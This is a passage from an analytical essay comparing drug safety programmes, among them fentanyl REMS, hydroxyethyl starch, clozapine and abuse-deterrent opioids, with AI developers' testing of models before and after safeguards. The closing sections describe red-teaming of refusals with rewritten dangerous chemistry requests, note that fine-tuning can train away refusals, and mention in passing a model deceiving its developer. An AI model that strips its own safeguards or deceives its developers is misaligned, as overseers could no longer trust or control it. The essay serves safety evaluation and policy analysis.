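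Participants seemed to know the rules. After a year, 87% of prescribers, 86% of pharmacists and 91% of patients in the manufacturers' surveys correctly answered that people without opioid tolerance should not take these drugs. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65% correct answers would show adequate understanding. The documents contained no target for reducing overdoses or other harm.

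The surveys were weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The manufacturers paid prescribers $125 to take part and closed each survey at about 300 responses. Over five rounds, only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted had answered before the surveys closed. More might have answered if the surveys had stayed open, so the 5.8% is not a normal response rate. But the prescribers who replied fastest may have been unusually conscientious, and respondents may have given the answers they thought they should give.

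In August 2015, more than three years into the programme, the FDA asked for an analysis of insurance claims to see who was getting the drugs. The manufacturers classed patients as lacking the required tolerance if they had not filled an opioid prescription that would supply a sufficient daily dose for at least the seven days before the fentanyl. By this test, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) lacked it. In a more detailed analysis a year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

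A regulator who had seen only the surveys would have thought the programme was working. The programme's rules also let the companies warn, suspend or deactivate a prescriber who prescribed the drugs to a patient without tolerance. Yet the companies reported no such prescriptions through their compliance system and removed no prescribers, even though they found thousands of these patients in their own analysis of claims.

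The FDA had also weakened one of the checks. At first, prescribers had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant" on a form. After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, the FDA replaced this with a statement that the prescriber understood opioid tolerance. A doctor could truthfully sign the new statement even if the patient was not opioid tolerant.

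Better education might not have solved the problem either. In the fourth year, 34% of the prescribers surveyed said they gave the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic non-cancer pain, a use the FDA had not approved. When the manufacturers asked why, the doctors mentioned that the drugs worked well, acted fast, or helped when other medicines had failed. The FDA's reviewers had already wondered whether such prescribers didn't know the approved use or disagreed with it, and more training is unlikely to change how those who disagree prescribe.

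In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". Rollman and colleagues criticise the agency for repeatedly asking for more data while changing little, and for taking eight to ten months to respond to the manufacturers' reports. They did not study how much the programme burdened patients and doctors, so their evidence does not show whether the benefits of stricter rules would have outweighed the added burden.

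The 51% figure is uncertain because claims could miss opioids that a patient paid for privately or received in hospital, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. The figure also covers only people who got the drugs, so it doesn't show how many people the programme protected. To work that out, we would need to know how many patients without tolerance would have received fentanyl without the programme.

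Prescription totals allow a rough comparison with the period before a safety programme began. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) studied these totals in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*. According to Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019), prescriptions fell in the programme's first year and then rose almost to their earlier level. Someone evaluating the programme after only 12 months could easily have mistaken a temporary drop for a lasting one.

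### Hydroxyethyl starch

European regulators faced similar evidence about hydroxyethyl starch and eventually took the drug off the market. Hospitals infuse starch solutions to restore blood volume after heavy bleeding. The main alternatives are crystalloids, simpler solutions such as saline.

By 2012, large randomised trials had found that starch increased deaths among patients with sepsis (a severe reaction to infection) and kidney injury among critically ill patients. Germany's medicines agency asked for an EU review. The resulting restrictions, set out in the European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxyethyl-starch solutions (HES) no longer to be used in patients with sepsis* (2013), became binding on 19 December 2013. Doctors were no longer to give starch to patients with sepsis or burns or to critically ill patients. They could still use it for up to 24 hours to treat sudden blood loss if crystalloids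 alone were not enough, but had to monitor the patient's kidneys afterwards.

The regulators also required studies of how doctors used starch under these rules. The two manufacturers, Fresenius Kabi and B. Braun, each ran one, and the results became available in 2017. Between 69% and 77.5% of use in these studies departed from the product information in some way. Doctors were still giving starch to patients who were critically ill or had sepsis.

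In January 2018 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee, PRAC, recommended suspending the drug. The final recommendation was up to the CMDh, which represents the member states. The agency's *Hydroxyethyl starch solutions* reports that in April the European Commission asked both bodies whether a suspension would leave some patients without a treatment they needed, and whether new measures could work. PRAC again recommended suspension. The CMDh agreed that the risks were serious, but noted that the earlier measures had had some effect and that starch had a place in some countries' practice. It decided that stronger measures "would effectively ensure" that patients at risk did not get the drug.

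The Commission made this decision binding on 17 July 2018, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxyethyl starch (HES) containing medicinal products*. From then on, the companies could supply only accredited hospitals, where the relevant staff had trained in the safe use of starch. The packaging carried prominent warnings. The companies also wrote to health professionals and had to run another study to see whether these measures worked.

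For that study, the companies examined the charts of 1,851 patients who received starch between May 2019 and September 2020 in 32 accredited hospitals across nine countries. The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC non-interventional imposed PASS final study report assessment report* (2022) reports that 23.9% of 1,863 prescriptions departed from the product information. In 18.9%, the doctor used starch for something other than its approved purpose, and in 6.55% (122 prescriptions), the patient had a condition that ruled it out. Some prescriptions broke both rules. Only 0.16% broke the limits on dose and duration. The report sometimes describes the 6.55% as a share of the non-compliant prescriptions, but 122 is 6.55% of all of them.

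The average concealed enormous differences between countries:

| Country | Hospitals | Prescriptions | Share outside the product information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | 660 | 5.7% |
| France | 6 | 305 | 39.9% |
| Spain | 3 | 255 | under 20% |
| Czech Republic | 4 | 224 | under 20% |
| Hungary | 3 | 121 | under 20% |
| Belgium | 2 | 119 | 94.1% |
| Poland | 1 | 81 | 25.9% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 60 | 85.0% |
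| Italy | 2 | 38 | 81.6% |

France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy supplied 28% of the prescriptions but roughly 70% of the departures. If Germany had supplied fewer patients and Belgium more, the same prescribing behaviour would have produced a much worse average. The national figures are also uncertain because several countries were represented by only one or two hospitals. PRAC could not say whether the French and Italian hospitals were typical of their countries.

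The committee had more information from Belgium and the Netherlands. At one Belgian hospital, doctors gave starch to all 60 patients for vascular complications of anaesthesia. At the other, most prescriptions were for caesarean sections, and other Belgian hospitals confirmed that they used starch to prevent a fall in blood pressure during the operation. The Dutch hospital mostly used it in heart surgery. One Belgian hospital had written the unapproved use into its standard treatment protocol.

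PRAC concluded that these doctors knew the rules, since every hospital had gone through the training. The near-perfect compliance with the dose limits also suggested that doctors were choosing which restrictions to follow. Unlike people who tamper with a drug to abuse it, they presumably thought they were helping their patients. The programme had tried to change doctors' behaviour mainly by informing them, but these doctors were breaking rules they already knew.

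The committee accepted that perfect compliance might be impossible, but did not say what rate of non-compliance it would tolerate. It was most concerned about the patients whom starch was known to endanger. Among the 1,863 prescriptions, 66 were for critically ill patients, 41 for patients with kidney impairment and 18 for patients with sepsis. Fresenius Kabi estimated from its sales that about 679,000 patients a year received its products in the European Economic Area. If 6.55% of them had a condition that ruled out starch, that would be about 44,000 people a year. The committee warned that the exposure estimates were rough, so this figure indicates only the scale.

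The manufacturers pointed out that doctors had filed only nine reports of adverse reactions between 2019 and March 2021, none of them fatal. PRAC gave this little weight, I think rightly. Patients who need starch are often very ill and receive several treatments at once, and kidney failure or death may come much later, so a doctor may never connect the harm to the infusion. The trials could detect it because they compared similar patients with and without starch.

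The companies offered to add annual retraining with a test, yearly accreditation of hospital departments, and a letter in which department heads confirmed proper use. Shortly before the decision, they also proposed a database for the four countries with the worst results. Hospitals would enter the reason for each use, and the companies would supply only hospitals with less than 20% non-compliance. PRAC doubted that more education would change deliberate choices. It objected that hospitals would fill in the database after the patient had received the drug, and that more paperwork would be a burden in emergencies. It also expected few hospitals to join another study, which might make it impossible to tell whether the new measures worked.

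Nine members of the committee disagreed. They noted that non-compliance had fallen from at least 69% to 24%, that the programme worked quite well in several countries, and that most patients now received a single short infusion, which they thought carried minimal risk to the kidneys. They also thought that cutting off supply to departments that misused starch could work where training had failed. The majority responded to some of these points in its report. It noted that no dose was known to be safe for vulnerable patients, and that use in Belgium and the Netherlands seemed to have got worse since the earlier studies, though it was cautious about that comparison.

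The dissenters had a reasonable point about cutting off supply, because it does not depend on persuading anyone. Their comparison with the earlier studies is less reassuring, since a large improvement can still leave too much risk. How much risk is too much depends partly on what patients would lose without the drug, and the case for starch was weak. Other treatments were available, and the trials of its benefits and safety in surgery and trauma that regulators had requested in 2013 were still unfinished.

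On 10 February 2022, PRAC recommended suspension by a majority, and this time the member states' body agreed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.5.2022* (2022) made the suspension binding, but let a country postpone it for up to 18 months if public health required it. During any postponement, companies had to stop supplying a hospital as soon as they learned it was breaking the rules. To get the suspension lifted, they would have to show that starch benefited some group of patients more than it harmed them, and propose measures that could keep it away from those at risk.

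Regulators had known about the danger to patients with sepsis since 2013, and PRAC said that the risks of incorrect use were not new. In autumn 2021 the same committee had reviewed the routine safety data and kept its favourable verdict on starch. It changed that verdict a few months later because of evidence about how doctors were using starch. In 2018 the member states had predicted that the new measures would keep starch away from the patients it could harm, but the study they required showed that the prediction was wrong.

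### Clozapine

A forecast can also become too pessimistic. Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped, and for some at risk of suicide. It can cause severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can catch it early enough for a doctor to intervene.

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989. Manufacturers ran separate patient registries until the agency approved a single REMS for all versions of the drug in September 2015, as the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* explains. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and prescribers had to report blood test results before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. The programme had problems from the start. Within two months the FDA extended the deadlines for certifying prescribers and pharmacies so that patients would not lose access,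 and by 2023 it had for some time chosen not to enforce some requirements.

In September 2023 the FDA announced a full re-evaluation to find out whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health professionals now knew more about it, and how reliably they tested patients' blood. It reviewed the literature and its own database of adverse events, and worked on new studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in electronic health data. Together these covered 20 years of data from different kinds of healthcare.

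The risk remained, and the FDA (2025) describes it as greatest in the first months of treatment and lower afterwards, but never zero. However, more prescribers appeared to understand the danger, and medical training and clinical guidelines covered the tests much better than in 1989. Outside advisers met on 19 November 2024 and generally agreed that doctors should keep testing but that the programme's paperwork and training were no longer necessary. Patients and carers told the meeting that the programme could make treatment harder to get.

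The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the REMS on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June. It judged that the label, with its boxed warning and a new guide for patients, was enough to ensure that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. It also expected that removing the REMS would help more patients get the drug.

The FDA judges the need for a REMS against ordinary care, and ordinary care had changed. A "before" judgement can therefore go out of date as well as an "after" one, even if the drug is as dangerous as it was. Keeping the programme would also have left some patients without clozapine after other drugs had already failed them.

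When the FDA ended the programme, it made a new forecast that enough doctors will keep ordering the tests even though no pharmacy has to see the results. Its studies mostly observed doctors who worked under the registries or the REMS, though the FDA had already stopped enforcing parts of the REMS. The FDA's announcement gives no figure for how often doctors tested their patients, or for how much testing could decline before the risks outweighed the benefits again. Prescribers also no longer send their results to a central programme, so anyone checking the forecast will have to look for the tests in insurance claims and medical records.

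## What happens when people defeat a medicine's protection on purpose?

The doctors who gave starch to the wrong patients only had to ignore a rule. Most safety measures for medicines fail in a similar way, because people neglect them or disagree with them. Opioid painkillers also attract people who want a high and will work to get past the manufacturer's safeguards. An extended-release tablet holds enough opioid for many hours, so releasing the whole dose at once produces a much stronger effect. Since about 2010, manufacturers have sold tablets designed to prevent this. These abuse-deterrent opioids are the closest medical precedent for a safeguard that users deliberately try to defeat.

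### Attacking the tablet before it goes on sale

The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) advises companies that develop opioids meant to deter abuse. It defines abuse as intentional use of a drug, even once, for a desirable psychological or physical effect instead of treatment. A property counts as abuse-deterrent if studies show that it meaningfully deters abuse. It does not have to prevent abuse entirely, because the product must eventually release its opioid to the patient. Some products use a physical or chemical barrier, and others contain a second drug that blocks the opioid if someone tampers with them. As of 2015, none of these technologies had proved successful against the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets or capsules.

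The FDA describes four categories of study. Companies do the first three before the product goes on sale.

| Category | What researchers do | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory manipulation | Try to defeat the protection, and record how much effort it takes | Whether people will make that effort |
| 2. Pharmacokinetics | Measure how much opioid reaches the blood, and how fast, from intact and manipulated products | How much people enjoy the effect |
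| 3. Human abuse potential | Have recreational opioid users rate the manipulated product, the unprotected drug and a placebo | What people do when they can choose another drug or another way of taking it |
| 4. Post-market | Track abuse, overdose and death after launch, and compare them with earlier years and other opioids | Whether the new formulation caused the change |

In Category 1 testing, researchers deliberately attack the protection, starting with simple methods and moving to sophisticated ones until they defeat it. The FDA suggests that they consider asking people who abuse opioids how they would do it. The agency expects the protection to fail eventually, so the useful result is how hard the researchers had to work compared with similar products. Later studies use the methods that released the most opioid. Medicines regulators have therefore already accepted the practice, also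 used by AI developers, of having skilled people attack a safeguard before release.

In category 3, volunteers rate how much they like each drug from 0 to 100, where 50 means they neither like nor dislike it. If C is the average peak score for the unprotected drug and T is the score for the manipulated product, the protection has removed this share of the liking:

(C − T) / (C − 50)

The company sets a minimum percentage reduction in advance and must show statistically that the true reduction is larger. One such study tested Opana ER, a painkiller discussed below, in 38 people who snorted it. FDA staff, including Fields (2017) in *Regulatory History of Opana ER*, reported average liking scores of 87.8 for the unprotected opioid and 70.3 for the protected product. By the formula, the protection removed about 46% of the liking.

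Researchers can't test injection so directly. A tablet's inactive ingredients may be dangerous in the bloodstream, so volunteers receive a clean solution containing the amount of opioid that someone could extract from the tablet. This protects the volunteers, but the study cannot reveal harm from the inactive ingredients.

On the label, a company may claim only what the evidence supports for each way of taking the drug. After studies in the first three categories, it can say, for example, that its product has properties "expected to deter" snorting. It must add that abuse is still possible and that these studies may not fully predict what happens after launch. To say that the product has reduced abuse, it needs post-market data. The FDA sets no numerical threshold for either claim. It may also require a company to revise the label if people learn to defeat the protection or move to a more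 dangerous form of abuse.

A detailed account of the laboratory attacks would help people who want to copy them, so labels describe these studies only in general terms. For the same reason, when FDA staff presented their tests of Opana ER at a public meeting in 2017, they published the results but replaced the tools and temperatures with letter codes. A regulator can therefore disclose how well a safeguard resisted an attack without explaining how to carry it out.

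### What happened to OxyContin

OxyContin is an extended-release form of the opioid oxycodone. The FDA approved it in 1995, and in April 2010 it approved a new version with a polymer that makes the tablet harder to crush and turns it into a gel when wet. Advisers had pointed out in 2009 that the new version would not protect people who swallowed extra tablets whole. They thought it was essential to study actual abuse after launch, according to an FDA summary quoted in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020), testimony for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

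In April 2013, the FDA allowed Purdue Pharma to state on the label of reformulated OxyContin that the tablet's properties should make injection difficult and reduce snorting (FDA, 2013). Pink Sheet's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible* noted that the agency had also reviewed post-market data, but that the label included only laboratory and drug-liking studies. The FDA also ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original version for safety reasons, so it would not approve generic copies of that version. Safety claims can thus be worth a lot of money to a manufacturer, which is one reason for the regulator to check the company's tests itself.

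The FDA's outside advisers discussed four post-market studies in September 2020, ten years after the new tablet's launch. The results in the table come from MDedge's report on the meeting, and the FDA's assessments come from MDedge and Wolfe.

| Study | Size | Result | FDA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People being assessed for substance use or entering addiction treatment | 66,897 assessments | Snorting and injection of OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids | Non-oral abuse fell, but the evidence on overall abuse was not compelling |
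| Calls to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposure fell by up to 28% immediately after the change | Wider trends might explain the fall |
| People entering methadone clinics or other treatment programmes | 63,528 people | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% relative to other opioids, with no data on how people took it | Mixed, and not compelling |
| Insurance claims of patients with opioid prescriptions | 297,836 on OxyContin and 659,673 on other opioids | No evidence of an effect on fatal or non-fatal overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdoses overall |

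The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection. Most of those who voted yes relied on the first study, and few thought the evidence was better than moderate. Only two advisers thought the tablet had reduced overall abuse of OxyContin, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. The panel could not agree on how large a reduction had to be to count as meaningful.

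The difficulty was partly that much else had changed around 2010. The authorities were closing "pill mills" (clinics that prescribed opioids freely), and more treatment centres were opening. Some doctors may have given the new tablet mainly to patients they considered at risk. The overdose study also followed people with prescriptions, so it would have missed many who took tablets prescribed to someone else.

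Even so, the results are consistent with the tablet's design. It made snorting and injection harder, and those forms of abuse seem to have fallen. It did nothing to prevent abuse by swallowing, and it could not stop anyone from taking a different opioid. According to Wolfe, abuse-deterrent products made up 2.2% of opioid prescriptions in 2011 (5.6 million of 258 million) and 1.8% in 2019. Once the old tablets ran out, almost the entire supply was protected for someone who would only ever abuse OxyContin, but only about 2% of prescriptions were protected for someone willing to take any opioid.

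FDA reviewers noted that some people had switched to other legal or illegal opioids. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, they thought overdoses of those drugs might have more than offset any benefit. Some advisers pointed out that more people had moved to heroin at about the time of the reformulation, but recognised that a causal link was hard to prove. Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reported that the FDA considered the net effect on public health unclear. Canada had a similar argument over whether to make such formulations compulsory. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes that most opioid-related deaths there did not involve snorting, smoking or injecting tablets, so even a perfect barrier would have prevented only a minority of them.

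The term "abuse-deterrent formulation" may itself have caused problems. In a survey of 320 health professionals who prescribed opioids, respondents were typically confused about its meaning. One adviser worried that the products gave doctors a false sense of security, and some advisers preferred "crush resistant", which describes the tablet without implying anything about how people will use it.

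### What happened to Opana ER

Opana ER was an extended-release form of oxymorphone, another strong opioid. The FDA approved it in 2006 and approved a crush-resistant version in December 2011. According to the FDA's *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information*, the agency decided the new tablet did not meet its standards for an abuse-deterrent product. It let the manufacturer, Endo, sell the tablet but not advertise the protection on the label.

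Endo replaced the old tablet in early 2012 and then asked the FDA to declare that Endo had withdrawn the original for safety reasons. That declaration would have forced generic copies off the market. The FDA refused in May 2013. HCPLive's *FDA Refuses to Remove Generic Opana from Market* (2013) reported that there was already some evidence that injection made up a greater share of abuse with the new version.

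Calls to poison centres later showed the change more clearly. Fields and other FDA staff gave the totals, from which one can work out yearly averages:

| Calls about Opana ER abuse | 2010–2011, old tablet | Mid-2013 to mid-2016, new tablet |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 290 (145 a year) | 190 (63 a year) |
| Snorting or inhaling | 98 (49 a year) | 39 (13 a year) |
| Injection | 19 (about 10 a year) | 53 (about 18 a year) |

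Abuse calls fell by more than half overall, but calls about injection, which can spread HIV and hepatitis C, nearly doubled. The total alone would have made the new tablet look like a great success. Each year there were about 36 fewer calls about snorting and 8 more about injection, though about a fifth of all calls had no information on how the person took the drug. If the new tablet caused the whole change, and a case of injection was more than about four and a half times as harmful as a case of snorting, the tablet did more harm than good.

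The reformulation probably did not cause the whole change. Prescriptions for Opana ER fell after 2011, which would have reduced calls of every kind. In a separate study of people assessed for substance use, injection of Opana ER had begun to rise before the reformulation, and Tennessee accounted for much of the increase. Tennessee also supplied 12.1% of that study's assessments after the reformulation, up from 2.3% before. The FDA's staff therefore analysed Tennessee and the other states separately, and also analysed a fixed group of 53 treatment sites. Each time, they found a shift from snorting towards injection among people who abused Opana ER, but not among those who abused the other opioids they compared.

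The displacement theory is hardest to reconcile with the data on generic versions, which lacked the new protection. After the reformulation, people injected them at a similar rate per tablet dispensed to the reformulated Opana ER. Injection of Opana ER might therefore have risen even if Endo had never changed the tablet, although respondents may have confused the products.

Interviews in Scott County, Indiana, provide more direct evidence that the tablet's design changed behaviour. After an HIV outbreak in 2015, researchers interviewed 25 people individually and 31 in groups, all of whom had injected drugs in the previous year. *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER* (Brooks, 2017) reports that several had moved from snorting to injecting because they could not crush the new tablet, though one would still have preferred to snort it. Brooks, of the US Centers for Disease Control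 and Prevention (CDC), concluded that some features of the new tablet had "unintentionally increased risk" of spreading infections. The researchers did not interview people who had given up the drug when they could no longer snort it, so the interviews cannot show how many people the tablet protected.

The protective ingredient could also injure people directly. In 2012, fifteen people in Tennessee developed a serious disorder in which small blood clots form throughout the body. The CDC's *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* found that the odds of having injected the new Opana ER were 35 times as high among patients as in the comparison group, though the small number of cases made the confidence interval wide (3.9 to 312). When FDA scientists later injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients, the animals' red blood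 cells broke down and their kidneys were damaged. The main cause was the polymer that made the tablet hard to crush, so a drug-liking study with a clean solution could not have detected this harm.

In March 2017, the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the reformulated drug no longer outweighed its risks. Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reported that the advisers were split over whether to remove it from the market or impose a strict REMS. In June, the FDA (2017) asked Endo to withdraw the tablet, and Endo agreed the following month. The agency had never tried to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. The harms it cited were to people who injected the drug, so the agency's benefit-risk judgement covered people the product was never meant for.

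At the March meeting, an FDA pharmacologist said that the laboratory and drug-liking results, together with the drug's weak effect when swallowed, "might predict" a move to injection. This was partly hindsight, since the FDA had done some of the laboratory work only in 2016. But the agency had already warned in its 2015 guidance that a product that deters snorting but not injection could push people towards injection.

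The earlier formula for residual risk leaves out this effect. When people try to get around a safeguard, the formula must also include the harm that the safeguard moves elsewhere or causes itself. If this harm is large enough, the product is more dangerous with the safeguard than without it. Estimating it requires counting harm from other routes and other drugs, which a study of the protected product alone will miss.

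### One tablet at a time

People who find a way to defeat a tablet's protection can tell others, and the FDA expects that this may happen over time. But each person still needs a supply of tablets and has to defeat them one by one. If this took 20 minutes per tablet, a thousand tablets would take more than 330 hours. Even a barrier that everyone knows how to overcome can therefore deter some abuse, and laboratory measurements of the effort required give some indication of how much. With AI safeguards, one person may do the hard work once, and everyone else may be able to copy the result with almost no effort.

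## What do AI developers report before and after safeguards?

AI developers can test the same model with and without its safeguards, which the makers of natalizumab could not do with their drug. How much they publish about these tests varies by company and has changed over time. OpenAI once planned to score each model for risk before and after safeguards, and to release it only if the second score was low enough.

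### OpenAI's paired scores

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing its most capable models for catastrophic risks. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In each area, OpenAI would rate a model Low, Medium, High or Critical, once before mitigation and once after.

OpenAI would release a model only if every score after mitigation was Medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if every such score was High or lower. A High score before mitigation required the company to tighten security, because someone who stole the model could run it without OpenAI's filters. If a model scored High for CBRN threats before mitigation and Medium after, OpenAI could release it, and anyone who saw both scores would know that the release depended on the safeguards. The FDA makes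 the same kind of judgment when it approves a drug only with a REMS, but it seldom states its conclusions about the drug both with and without the REMS.

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. In its system card for o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, OpenAI compared the model before and after mitigation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tasks, giving figures and describing its methods. Bowen and colleagues, who reviewed several companies' reports in early 2025, called the o1 card a valuable precedent.

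The paired scores had a flaw, however. OpenAI defined the levels mostly by what a model could do, such as helping someone with basic training to create a biological weapon. A filter makes such capabilities harder to use but does not remove them. To lower a score from High to Medium, OpenAI had to judge how well the safeguards would hold up against attackers and express that judgement on a scale designed mostly to measure capability. A reader who saw "Medium" could not tell whether the safeguards were strong or OpenAI had underestimated the attackers.

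OpenAI replaced the system in April 2025. The new framework has two levels, High and Critical, and both describe capability alone. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a level. If it has, they also write a Safeguards Report on the safeguards and the evidence that they work. OpenAI may release a model at the High level only if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development.

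This was more coherent, because OpenAI could now report a filter's failure rate directly, without converting it into a lower level of ability. But the "after" result no longer had its own level. An outsider could check whether a model released under the 2023 rules had scored Medium or lower, but under the 2025 rules learns only that OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient, which is true of every High or Critical model it releases. The change also removed the two lowest levels, so a model's rating no longer shows whether it is just below High or far below it.

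EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest ratings put the model at Critical for cybersecurity, and at High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. These ratings all describe the model before safeguards, so they would be the same however well the safeguards worked. Readers have to look for information about the model after safeguards in the safeguards chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which follow separate chapters on each capability.

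### Why one result is not enough

Bowen and colleagues argued for reporting both results in March 2025, a month before OpenAI dropped the paired scores. A "before" result alone can rule out an open-weight release, but it cannot show whether a dangerous model is safe to offer through an API, which connects users to the developer's own servers. An "after" result alone does not show how much damage the model could do if someone stole it or bypassed its safeguards.

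They combine the two results as follows:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as an open-weight model | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| **Dangerous abilities found without safeguards** | May be safe through an API with restrictions; not safe as an open-weight model | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

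For an open-weight release, the "before" and "after" results lead to much the same decision today. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals, so the decision has to depend almost entirely on the "before" result. For a model offered through an API, the refusal result is decisive if the model is dangerous. Bowen and colleagues also recommend that the developer protect such a model against theft and build highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

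The table requires someone to decide which abilities count as dangerous. Bowen and colleagues show how much depends on this decision in a case study of four models that newer ones have since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' abilities indirectly with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions look harmless enough that the models almost never refused them.

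To measure refusal, Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like they came from someone with bad intentions. They kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe, put them to each model, and used another AI system to judge whether the model had complied. The last two columns of the table apply two possible limits on accuracy, 60% and 80%, which they chose only for illustration.

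| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with | If more than 60% is too dangerous | If up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% | No release until safeguards improve | Release possible, but successors need better safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | API only | Release possible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with open weights | Release possible |
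| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with open weights | Release possible |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry knowledge, so a "before" test alone would not have distinguished them. With a limit of 60% on the refusal test, o1 could be released but GPT-4o could not. Raising the limit to 80% would make GPT-4o releasable too, without any change to the model.

The study is weak evidence about these particular models. With 39 requests, 10 to 15% is only four to six answers. If a model complied with five, its true rate on similar requests could plausibly be from 6% to 27%, so the results are too imprecise to rank the three more cautious models, though GPT-4o clearly did worse. The chemistry quiz also falls far short of testing whether someone could make a weapon. The researchers asked for help directly, without trying to trick the models, and it seems generous to call safeguards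 effective if they fail about one time in eight under those conditions.

### What companies reported in early 2025

In the same paper, Bowen and colleagues reviewed the reports of six developers.

| Developer and models | Tested without safeguards? | Tested with safeguards? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes | The most complete report in the review |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, with a "low-refusal" version | No | Did not explain how often that version still refused |
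| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes | Said refusals had become more frequent, but gave no rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Gave its CBRN result in one sentence, without saying which version it had tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | Briefly | Covered only crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No | Published no safety evaluation with the model |

Some of these gaps mattered more because users could remove the safeguards. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, so they could easily remove the safeguards that were in place when Google tested it. Meta's Llama 3.1 was an open-weight model, so the public most needed the "before" result. Meta did run cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so at least some safeguards must have remained.

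Outside evaluators did not supply the missing results. The UK's AI Safety Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mostly examined versions with safeguards, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

The table covers early 2025 and may not describe what the six companies do today, since all of them have released newer models. DeepSeek had changed its practice by September 2025, when it published a paper in *Nature* on its open-weight model R1, with a safety report that compared the model alone with the model behind the filters on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and found that the filters raised it considerably. But people who download R1 get the model without the filters. DeepSeek also acknowledged that they could weaken the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning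 it, so even the result for the model alone does not show how it behaves with all safeguards removed.

### Is one good argument enough?

Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that developers don't need results from both before and after safeguards. Engineers in other industries often defend a system with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe to operate in a particular setting. A developer could make such a case by showing either that the model is incapable of serious harm or that the safeguards reliably prevent it. If either argument succeeds, further tests would seem to add nothing. In early 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on the claim that its models lacked dangerous abilities, and Google emphasised that its models refused more often.

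They reply that the tests should also help people plan. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards are likely to be ready for a dangerous one. Tests of a well-protected model's abilities show how much harm it could do if its safeguards fail.

For a decision about a single harmless model, the objection seems right. The FDA reasons the same way. If a drug's benefits outweigh its risks with the label alone, it doesn't ask how the drug would do with a REMS. The objection is much weaker when the developer relies on safeguards, because nobody can say how good the "after" result has to be without knowing from the "before" result what harm the model could do. A filter that misses 1% of attacks may be fine for a model that could at worst help someone write a crude phishing email, but it may be far too weak for one that could help start a pandemic.

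Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge two limits to their proposal. First, someone could steal the helpful-only model that a company builds for the "before" test. Second, they designed the comparison for misuse by people. A test of a model's abilities is little help in predicting whether the model itself will deceive its developer.

### OpenAI's reports in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing far more than they had at the time of the 2025 review. Both report many results from tests without safeguards, but "without safeguards" can mean several things.

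OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. As safeguards, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds separate classifiers and other systems that can block a request or an answer.

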